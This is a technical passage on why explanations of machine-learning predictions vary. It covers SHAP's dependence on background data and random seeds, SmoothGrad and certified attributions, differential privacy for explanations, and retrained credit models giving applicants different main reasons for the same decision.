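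Hwang and colleagues also tested whether explanations are more stable when the model's prediction is confident. They compared predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the reverse was true for several kinds of model.

A likely reason is that SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and that difference has little to do with the model's confidence. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset had serious trouble with their debts. If the average prediction is also 6.7% and the model gives a safe borrower a 2% risk, the model is very confident, but the ten attributions add up to only −0.047. Many of them will be tiny, so small errors can change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did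 not test whether the rarity of defaults was the cause.

### Which random choice caused the variation

Fixing the seed does not control all the randomness in Kernel SHAP, because some of the draws it makes when sampling coalitions do not use the seed parameter. On the German Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues therefore could not isolate the effect of the background data. A lender that records the seed for Alice's explanation might still be unable to reproduce it.

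This limit matters less for the other three main datasets. They have eight or ten features, which form 256 or 1,024 coalitions, and the budgets covered all of them. The 42.9% disagreement on Give Me Some Credit must therefore come from the background data.

Tests with different numbers of background records support this. On Give Me Some Credit, top-three disagreement for the FT-Transformer fell from 49% of pairs with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero when the background was the entire training set. On German Credit, using the entire training set still left disagreement in about 9–13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Every run then had the same background, so coalition sampling is the most plausible source of the remaining disagreement.

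The study also used only one training-test split of each dataset, and five runs are too few to estimate rare errors for an individual. It didn't vary the coalition budget, so its results don't show how quickly the remaining disagreement on German Credit would disappear.

### When a stable background changes the answer

Kernel SHAP becomes much more stable when the training data is summarized with K-means, as the SHAP documentation suggests for larger problems. K-means sorts the records into clusters of similar people and replaces each cluster with one artificial person at its centre. The summary changes little from run to run, so the explanations hardly change either.

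Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, 78–90% of the K-means explanations had a different top three, depending on the model. Explanations from random samples varied more among themselves but were closer to the full-background explanation, at an average distance of 0.006–0.010, compared with 0.026–0.051 for K-means.

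For the neural networks, part of this gap may have another cause. The attributions and the average output should add up to the model's prediction, but for some FT-Transformer predictions the totals differed by as much as 0.216 between the two sets of runs, so something besides the background must have changed. The decision tree did not have this problem, and its results were just as clear. The top three features differed from the reference in 89% of explanations using K-means, compared with 6% of those using random samples.

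Arguably, the K-means explanations contain no error, because changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates this with a simple linear model whose output is 10. Against a background of zeros, the four attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points between 0 and 10, the average output is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both explanations are correct even though every sign has changed, because the first compares the output with zero and the second compares it with the average of 20.36.

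*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the background should match the question. Comparing Alice with all past applicants explains why her risk score differs from the average. To explain why the lender refused her when it approved others, the background should consist of approved applicants. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses this kind of method, comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Choosing the profile still requires judgment. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tests two ways of choosing an approved applicant for the comparison and points out that neither follows from the Shapley formula.

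K-means is usually meant to stand in for the training data rather than to answer a different question, and by that standard its explanations are wrong. The error arises because the model's output for an average person can differ from its average output for real people. Suppose a decision tree treats applicants with savings above 500 as safe, and a cluster contains three people with savings of 100, 100 and 1,600. Their average is 600, so the tree treats the average person as safe, although it would treat two of the three real people as risky. A linear model would not have this problem, since its output for the average equals the average of its outputs.

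By the same reasoning, each random sample of 100 people also defines its own target, and on Give Me Some Credit each explanation was exact for its own sample. But the sample matters only as a stand-in for everyone in the training data, so the variation between samples is ordinary sampling error, and using more people removes it. Rerunning K-means and averaging the results would not remove its error.

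A lender could also deliberately choose background data that makes a feature look unimportant, as people did in research cited by Hwang and colleagues. Anyone who checks a SHAP explanation therefore needs to know which background data it used and why, as well as how much the explanation varies between runs.

### Where SHAP hardly varies

SHAP can explain some models without sampling coalitions. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and collections of them by using the trees' structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth, so the time no longer doubles with every extra feature. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other model types, including linear models and some neural networks.

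TreeSHAP has no sampling error when the background data is fixed. Hwang and colleagues studied five kinds of model, three of them made of trees, but used the slower general method so that they could treat all five alike. A lender with boosted trees could use TreeSHAP to avoid coalition sampling, but would still need to fix the background data, because a new random sample for each run would bring back the variation that Hwang and colleagues found on Give Me Some Credit.

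TreeSHAP can also run without background data, by using the number of training examples that followed each branch. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes this version as the most widely used. Its explanations depend on how a tree is arranged as well as on what it computes, so they can differ for two trees that produce the same output for every input. Rerunning the method on either tree gives the same explanation each time, but at least one of the two explanations must misrepresent how the output depends on the features.

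Another way to avoid sampling is to explain groups of related features together. The credit model in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* has six groups, so an exact explanation takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. However, a grouped explanation is less specific. If the revolving credit group counts against an applicant, the explanation does not show whether the problem is a high balance or a low credit limit. A group's Shapley value also does not generally equal the sum of its features' separate values.

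When sampling is unavoidable, better estimators need fewer samples. Covert and Lee pair each sampled coalition with its opposite, made up of the features the first leaves out. Every feature then appears in one of the two, which cancels much of the random imbalance between features. Pairing reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of nine on average over four datasets. Their provably unbiased estimator performed far worse. On German Credit it needed more than 17,000 times as many samples as ordinary Kernel SHAP with pairing, so a tiny bias was well worth accepting. In one experiment, *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) matched the accuracy of the standard Python software with 250 coalitions instead of 500.

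Covert and Lee also provide a stopping rule, under which Kernel SHAP keeps sampling until every attribution's standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If that gap were 0.06 for Alice, each standard deviation would have to fall below 0.0006, small enough to rank her savings above her checking account if their true attributions were 0.055 and 0.050. An R version of Kernel SHAP, documented on RDocumentation, already returns a standard error for each attribution. But these measures cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not the error from using 100 background records to represent everyone else.

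The background data probably also explain why another study found so little variation. Conti and colleagues took 50 cases from each of four datasets and ran SHAP 50 times on every case. On two of the datasets, customer churn and diabetes, the attributions were the same in every run to the precision of the software, but Hwang and colleagues found different top-three features in 30% of pairs on their diabetes data. Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same background dataset and attribute the near-identical results to the large number of samples. If that background also stayed the same between runs and the samples covered all the coalitions, SHAP had no source of randomness left.

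Their results also favour SHAP over LIME. For random forests on the churn and diabetes data, SHAP had at least as many clearly separated top features as LIME in every case. The advantage was smaller on the heart disease data, where SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases and the reverse was true in 36%, counting ties for both.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several SHAP runs, as in the table for Alice, instead of a single explanation. This is better, but a list of six features with none in the stable core would not help her much. The lender could do the full calculation for a single contested refusal, which would leave no sampling error from coalitions or background data. Alice's would need 52 million runs of the model and take less than nine minutes at 100,000 runs per second.

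## Noise added on purpose: SmoothGrad and privacy protection

The sampling error in LIME and SHAP shrinks with more samples. Noise that engineers add on purpose, for clarity or privacy, can change the quantity being estimated or limit precision in a way that more computation can't fix.

### SmoothGrad

For a neural network that classifies images, the simplest explanation is the gradient: how much the score for a class, such as "gazelle", would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Drawn as a picture, the gradient usually looks grainy, with bright dots scattered far from the animal. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

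$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\eta_i),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the network's score for the class, $n$ the number of copies and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. They found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the results changed little beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's pictures were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients.

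Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no independent record of which pixels the network relied on. They also acknowledge that the grainy pictures may be faithful, since pixels scattered across the image might be central to the network's decision.

### The gradient of a blurred model

To see what SmoothGrad estimates, define a blurred model $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\eta)]$, whose output is the average of the original model's outputs over all noisy copies of $x$. Moving $x$ slightly moves every copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

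$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\nabla\,\mathbb E[f(x+\eta)]=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\eta)].$$

SmoothGrad's average approaches the right-hand side as $n$ grows, so it estimates the exact gradient of the blurred model. This holds for models without jumps, such as ordinary neural networks. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy of the input, and SmoothGrad would return zero even where the blurred tree has a slope.

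Most image networks use the ReLU function, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, as a building block. At $x=-0.1$ the function is flat, so its gradient is 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, a copy lands above zero, where the gradient is 1, if the noise exceeds 0.1. This happens with probability $\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.31$, so the average tends to 0.31 as the number of copies grows.

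With 50 copies, the result averages 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.065, which falls to about 0.0065 with 5,000 copies. More copies make the results more consistent across runs but no closer to the gradient of the original function. Reducing the noise would bring them closer. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, SmoothGrad's result is practically zero.

Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values of the gradients instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

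The noise also produces images with invalid pixel values. A pixel already at maximum brightness exceeds the valid range in half of its noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range values as a separate source of noise in SmoothGrad's pictures and measures its share at up to 12.6%.

### When the blurred answer is more useful

The argument for SmoothGrad is that a raw gradient describes too small a neighbourhood. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from an image to a noisy copy that looked the same to the human eye, and recorded the gradient for a single pixel at each step. The gradient fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image correctly.

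The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(300x)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so raising $x$ by 0.5 always raises the output by between 0.48 and 0.52. But the gradient is $1+3\cos(300x)$, which swings between −2 and 4. At some points it is negative, even though any increase in $x$ of more than 0.02 raises the output. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the ripple averages out and SmoothGrad tends to 1 as the number of samples grows.

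Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, made this argument more precise. They compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a simplified LIME that fits a straight line to the model's outputs at normally distributed copies of the input, without weights, penalty or feature selection. With unlimited copies, the two methods give the same attributions. For feature $i$, both tend to

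$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a random copy of the input. SmoothGrad's target is therefore also the slope of the best straight line through the model's outputs in the region that the noise covers. On data about bankruptcies and online shopping, the two explanations were already close with 100 copies.

SmoothGrad's limit therefore has the lowest possible infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues define it, if one tests explanations with random changes of the same size as the noise. In the ReLU example, the infidelity for such changes is 0.0084 for the raw gradient of 0 and 0.0046 for SmoothGrad's value of 0.31. The raw gradient is better for very small changes, because raising $x$ from −0.1 to −0.05, for example, leaves the output at zero.

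Both answers can therefore be faithful to the model's behaviour, but over different distances. Anyone who uses SmoothGrad needs a reason for the distance they choose, and getting a clear picture is a weak reason. In a loan decision, the noise added to savings could match the amount an applicant might realistically save in a year.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast the blurred explanation can change. If the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, the explanations of two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Gr/2\sigma$. More noise tightens this limit, so similar applicants are guaranteed more similar explanations, but each explanation then describes a larger region around the applicant.

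In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the graininess to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels, and dispute that it is noise. Methods such as SmoothGrad hide this by explaining a smoother substitute for the network. The paper measures the resulting "explanation gap" by comparing how much fine detail the explanations of the network and its substitute contain.

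Their alternative is to smooth the network itself by replacing ReLU with a rounded version before training. The plain gradients became less grainy on all three image datasets tested, and they describe the model actually in use. However, this approach can't help explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

### Removing the important pixels

If an explanation ranks pixels correctly, deleting the top ones should destroy the information a network needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every image, replaced the top share with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new network indicated a better ranking.

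The retraining is needed because networks fail on images that look unlike those they were trained on. Hooker and colleagues blanked a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large image collection, and an existing network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images still reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall came from the images' unfamiliar look.

The table gives the accuracy of new networks on collections of bird and food photographs after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Each figure for altered images is an average over five networks, and the noise methods used 15 copies of each image. VarGrad ranks pixels by the variance of their gradients across the copies.

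| Ranking of pixels | Birds (Birdsnap) | Food (Food 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, and much worse than chance. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The small number of copies can't fully explain this, because sampling error alone would make the ranking resemble a random one, and the squared version used the same number of copies.

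Squaring each gradient before averaging turned one of the worst pixel rankings into one of the best. Squaring stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling and moves pixels with strongly negative gradients from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But squaring a single gradient, without any noise, gave results only slightly better than random. Most of the gain came from combining squaring with averaging, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

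A weakness of the test is that it uses a new network rather than the one being explained, and the new network may learn from pixels that the old one ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a network can also learn from the positions of the blanked pixels, for example if they trace the outline of a bird. This might account for part of SmoothGrad's poor result.

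The benchmark is therefore good evidence against using SmoothGrad's ranking to identify the most informative pixels. It doesn't contradict the derivation, because a correct gradient of the blurred model can still be a poor guide to which pixels are informative. The squared version measures how strongly the output reacts to changes in a pixel at inputs near the original, whether the output rises or falls. This seems closer to what people mean by an important pixel.

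### Certified attributions

Random noise can also provide guarantees about explanations. A change to an image too small for a person to see can drastically alter an attribution while the prediction stays the same. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) use noise to find the pixels whose attributions can't be altered this way.

Their method makes 100 noisy copies of an image, explains each one, and records whether each pixel is in the top $K$% of attributions. If a pixel gets the same result in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, the method certifies it as important or unimportant. Otherwise it abstains. A certified result stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

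$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With noise of 0.15 and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. Because the method estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers only small changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of total length 0.10 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only 0.00026.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five networks, with 100 images. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels of plain gradients at the level of the input image. The best methods overall were RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers.

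Gradients taken at the network's last layer had high certification rates because they formed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the test combined four images into one, these gradients pointed to the right image no more often than chance. The certificate applies to the vote among noisy copies, which may differ from the explanation of the original image.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of earlier methods that smooth the classifier, since the guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier and not the original. In one example, LIME highlights parts of a photograph that are enough for the network to recognize a sea turtle, but revealing three more parts changes the classification to "coral reef".

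Their method estimates how often this happens by revealing a few extra parts at random and running the original model. About 150 runs are enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence. The randomness is only sampling error, which more runs reduce.

The objection does not apply when the averaged model makes the decisions, because explaining the average then explains the model in use. For example, some systems resist attacks by running a model on many random subsets of the input and combining the answers. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, compute attributions for such systems from outputs the systems already produce, and prove that the attributions resist certain attacks.

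### Differential privacy

Explanations can also reveal information about people other than the recipient. Someone who collects many SHAP explanations may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the background data. *Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn in this way. As Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, define it, a random procedure $F$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

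$$\Pr[F(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A procedure without randomness could meet this condition only by ignoring the data, so some noise is unavoidable.

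The *Laplace mechanism* adds to each published number random noise $z$ with density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest total change that one record can make to the numbers. Changing a record then changes the probability density of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires with $\delta=0$.

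Suppose Alice's lender uses all 790 past applications as background data and wants to protect those records. The model outputs a probability, so each attribution lies between −1 and 1 when a single person supplies the missing values. Each final attribution is an average over the 790 people, so replacing one person changes it by at most 2/790, and changes all 16 attributions together by at most about 0.04. Noise of scale $b\approx 0.04$ is therefore enough for $\varepsilon=1$.

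If two attributions are a distance $g$ apart, the noise reverses their order with probability

$$\tfrac14\Bigl(2+\frac gb\Bigr)e^{-g/b}.$$

With a gap of 0.05, the chance that the published order is reversed is about 23%. If Alice's savings and checking account had attributions of 0.055 and 0.050, their medians in the five SHAP runs, that chance would be 47%, so their published order would be almost random.

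Averaging 100 releases would almost eliminate the error for the larger gap, but every fresh draw uses up part of the *privacy budget*, the total $\varepsilon$ that the lender allows. The privacy losses from 100 releases at $\varepsilon=1$ add up to $\varepsilon=100$, which is too high to protect anyone. To stay within a total of 1, each release would need noise of scale 4, and their average would be ten times as noisy as a single release with noise of scale 0.04. More careful accounting gives a lower total for repeated releases, but not low enough to make averaging worthwhile.

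*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that private explanations necessarily differ each time for the same input, which undermines the idea that they give the true reasons for a prediction. But a lender, for example, can store the first noisy explanation and repeat it on request. Under differential privacy, any further use of a published result causes no additional privacy loss.

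Storing the explanation doesn't remove its error, just as fixing the seed doesn't. However, the lender can publish the scale of the noise, because the scale doesn't depend on anyone's data. Here, the lender could tell Alice that each number is within 0.12 of the exact attribution 95% of the time. Her explanation would then be imprecise by a known amount rather than false, although she would learn very little from an attribution of 0.055 with a margin of 0.12.

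### Explanations from private records

Larger datasets need less noise because each person has less influence on the result. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, fit a LIME-like linear formula to real records near the input, adding noise at every step of the fitting. They explained 1,000 film reviews at $\varepsilon=0.1$, drawing on a collection of millions. On average, 3.9 of the top five words matched LIME's. The privacy noise may not account for all of the difference, because LIME's own lists vary between runs.

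On 1.5 million census records, the explanation's average error exceeded that of the best possible formula by 0.00026 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and by about 22 times as much at $\varepsilon=0.01$. More computation could not make up for this. Near the best formula, the added noise outweighed the remaining improvement, so further steps used up budget with almost no gain.

Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new input is close enough to one the system has already explained, the person receives a copy of that explanation, which uses none of the budget. Otherwise, the fitting starts from a suitable earlier explanation and needs fewer steps. After 4,500 explanations, the system could produce 4,500 more using only its published results, but with larger errors.

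With this method, an explanation can depend on who else has asked. Alice's could be a copy of one written for a similar applicant, and she might have received a different one if she had applied a day earlier. The method bounds the error from copying when the two inputs are close, but it doesn't remove this dependence.

All of this protects the people in the dataset. Protecting Alice's own details from someone who sees her explanation is much harder, since the explanation would have to look nearly the same whatever she had written in her application. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) argues that differential privacy for the inputs would give different people almost identical Shapley value explanations. Here privacy conflicts with faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to depend on the input.

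### Models trained with noise

A developer can instead add the noise during training. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can change the model in one step and adds normally distributed noise to every update. Any explanation computed only from the finished model then has the same privacy guarantee for the training data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on explanations, warns that the guarantee doesn't cover separate background data or a new applicant's details.

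Private training makes the noise part of the model, so rerunning an exact explainer on that model gives the same explanation every time. Manna and Sett found that explanations of private and ordinary networks were largely uncorrelated for chest X-rays on which the two networks gave the same answer. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports that private training changed the order of the most important features in decision trees. As with ordinary retraining, each explanation can still be faithful to its own model.

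A model trained under strict privacy may learn little for an explanation to show. Patel and colleagues trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell as privacy tightened, from 83.6% without privacy to 81% at $\varepsilon=10$, 74% at $\varepsilon=2$ and 52% at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Similar networks that classified facial expressions reached 51% at the strictest setting, and the explanation of one of their errors scattered influence randomly over the face. That explanation may well have been accurate, because the network had learned so little.

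Adding noise only to the explanation avoids this damage. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) compared the two approaches at $\varepsilon=1.2$. With noise on the SHAP values, the explanations kept eight of the original top ten features, and the fraud detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With noise on the trained model's weights, the explanations kept seven, and the detector's score fell to 0.50. Both approaches reduced the accuracy of an attack that guesses who was in the training data to about 50%, no better than chance.

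Noise in a published explanation can give Alice the wrong main reason for a refusal, but it doesn't change her score or the lender's decision. Noise in the model can change her score, and therefore whether the lender refuses her.

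## Retraining a model with a different random seed

When a lender retrains its model on the same data, the new model may be as accurate as the old one but treat some applicants differently. The existence of different but equally accurate models is called *model multiplicity*, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Multiplicity affects explanations even when the explainer is exact.

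### Why equally accurate models use features differently

The random draws in training (starting weights, the order of examples, the rows and columns given to each tree) matter most when two features carry much of the same information. For example, people with high incomes tend to have a low debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes towards debt payments), so a model can make nearly the same predictions by relying more on either feature.

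Suppose we rescale both features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reverse the sign of the ratio so that higher is safer. Call them $x_1$ (income) and $x_2$ (the reversed ratio), and let their correlation be 0.85. Model A gives a safety score of $0.55x_1+0.45x_2$, and model B gives $0.45x_1+0.55x_2$. The two scores differ by $0.1(x_1-x_2)$, which has variance

$$0.1^2\times 2(1-0.85)=0.003.$$

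A typical difference is therefore about 0.05, while the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.96. The models fit the training data almost equally well, so the random draws can determine which model training produces.

If Alice is one standard deviation below average on both features, both models give her a score of −1. With the average applicant as background, her Shapley values under model A are −0.55 for income and −0.45 for the ratio. Under model B, they are −0.45 for income and −0.55 for the ratio. The decision is the same, but the main reason for it is income under model A and the ratio under model B.

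Boosted trees can magnify a small initial advantage. If the first tree splits on income, the later trees fit the remaining error, and the ratio can do little to reduce it. In an idealized calculation by Caraker and colleagues, the feature chosen first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The imbalance is smaller in real trees because one split captures only part of the information in a feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts 5.3 times as many splits, but they measured 2.0 times as many for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

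### How often the two features swap places

In their main example, Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP can rank income first in roughly half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. This is an illustration, and their own test gave a much lower figure. On simulated data for 10,000 people, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order reversed 8% of the time across 25 models. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never swapped, because one clearly mattered more. Features have to be similar in importance as well as correlated before their order becomes unstable.

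The main reason for a refusal is less stable when more correlated features could be that reason. In another simulation, which included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the refusal. This figure appears to count every applicant for whom at least one model disagreed, so any two models would disagree less often.

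It is unclear how much two features must differ in importance for their order to stay the same across seeds. At a correlation of 0.9, the order reversed 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments when the true effects differed by 0.2, and never reversed in another. A lender therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether its explanations would change after retraining. It has to retrain the model and compare the explanations.

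### The "Attribution Impossibility"

Caraker and colleagues also prove a theorem about such cases. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP value over many people. They define three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is *faithful* to a model $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
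- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there is a model $f$ in which $j$ matters more and a model $f'$ in which $k$ matters more. This is called the *Rashomon property*. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But $k$ matters more in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ first.

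This argument doesn't depend on correlation. One fixed list can't match two models that order even one pair of features differently, whatever the reason for the difference. The theorem relies almost entirely on the assumption that such models exist. How common they are doesn't matter, so it would hold even if only one retraining in a million reversed the order.

Caraker and colleagues use correlation to argue that the assumption is realistic. If swapping two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training method treats all features alike, then each order is equally likely, and any fixed ranking of the pair is wrong for half of all models. Real features, including income and the debt-to-income ratio, are rarely exactly interchangeable in this way.

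The authors checked the proof by computer, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but not that a particular dataset satisfies them. Training without randomness avoids the problem only while the data stay the same. When they fixed the seed, switched off the random sampling and trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when the data were unchanged and the training method used random sampling.

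### How common the instability is

To measure how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

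They describe 68% as a conservative figure, because a test with 20 models will miss about two thirds of pairs whose true reversal rate is exactly 10%. But the test also produces false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and one such pair makes the whole dataset count as unstable. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. False alarms may partly explain why datasets with many features did so badly, and they mean that the true share could be lower than 68% as well as higher.

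Their breast cancer results give a better idea of how much of a ranking changes. When all 50 models had the same training and test data, 23% of the 435 pairs of features were unstable. When each model had its own random split into training and test data, 37% were unstable, but that figure includes the effects of training on different data and explaining different patients as well as the effect of the seed.

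The least stable pair was the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98 and changed order 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order only 2% of the time. In a dataset of 32,581 real loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

### Overall rankings and individual explanations

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models to predict which of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default. The models had the same settings but different seeds. They don't specify what the seeds controlled. Accuracy varied little, with a median of 79.5% and a reported 95% interval of 79.3% to 79.8%.

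They ranked the 79 features by total absolute SHAP value in each model. The most important feature, the customer's credit limit, came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September 2005 came second in 93 models. The least important feature came last in all 100. Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One that recorded whether the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different places, from 15th to 61st. Other months' records probably carry much of the same information, so the models could use them interchangeably.

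Kendall's W was 0.98, close to perfect agreement. It is high because the many clearly important or clearly unimportant features keep roughly the same ranks, which outweighs the changes in the middle. These results are reassuring for a lender that wants to know what its model generally relies on. But the ranks are based on totals over all customers, and an individual's main reasons can change while the totals stay the same.

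Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured this for individuals in 2022, partly on the same Taiwanese data. For each of three datasets, they took the best of 408 configurations of logistic regression and neural networks and trained it 100 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also formed a broader set of the 36 best models from their search, which could differ in type and settings. Every model received the same SHAP samples and background data, so all the variation came from the models.

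The table shows how often two models gave the same person different explanations. Two top-three lists count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has opposite signs. A contradiction means that one of the top five features raised the person's risk in one explanation and lowered it in the other.

| Dataset | Top three differ, new seed | Top three differ, broader set | Contradiction, new seed | Contradiction, broader set |
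|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 0.6% | 24% |

On the credit card data, changing only the model's seed changed a person's top three reasons about half the time. The contrast with Lin and Wang's stable totals may be partly due to the different types of model, but it still shows that a stable overall ranking is weak evidence that an applicant's reasons are stable.

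An unstable overall ranking also doesn't imply that individual explanations are unstable. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations are on average at least as unstable as the overall ranking, because averaging over people reduces the noise but leaves the gap between features unchanged. But if income matters far more than the debt-to-income ratio for half of the applicants, and far less for the other half, the two features are nearly tied overall. Their order may then change with every retraining, while each applicant's main reason stays the same.

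Agreement between models' predictions is also a poor guide to whether their explanations agree. On two of their three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models agreed about a person's risk and how much their explanations agreed. On the third, explanations varied somewhat more for people whose predictions varied more. With a threshold that accepted half of all applicants, two models made different decisions about 4–13% of people, depending on the dataset and how the models were chosen.

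### Neural networks with more stable explanations

Attributions for neural networks can be more stable than in the breast cancer experiment, where 87% of pairs changed order across retrained networks. Caraker and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds to classify sentences as positive or negative. They measured each word's importance by the model's attention to it. Of neighbouring pairs of words, 14.5% were unstable, and the word rankings for whole sentences had an average correlation of 0.96. Training for three times as long did not change the share of unstable pairs. All five versions began from the same pretrained model, which probably kept them similar. Attention is a different measure from SHAP, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

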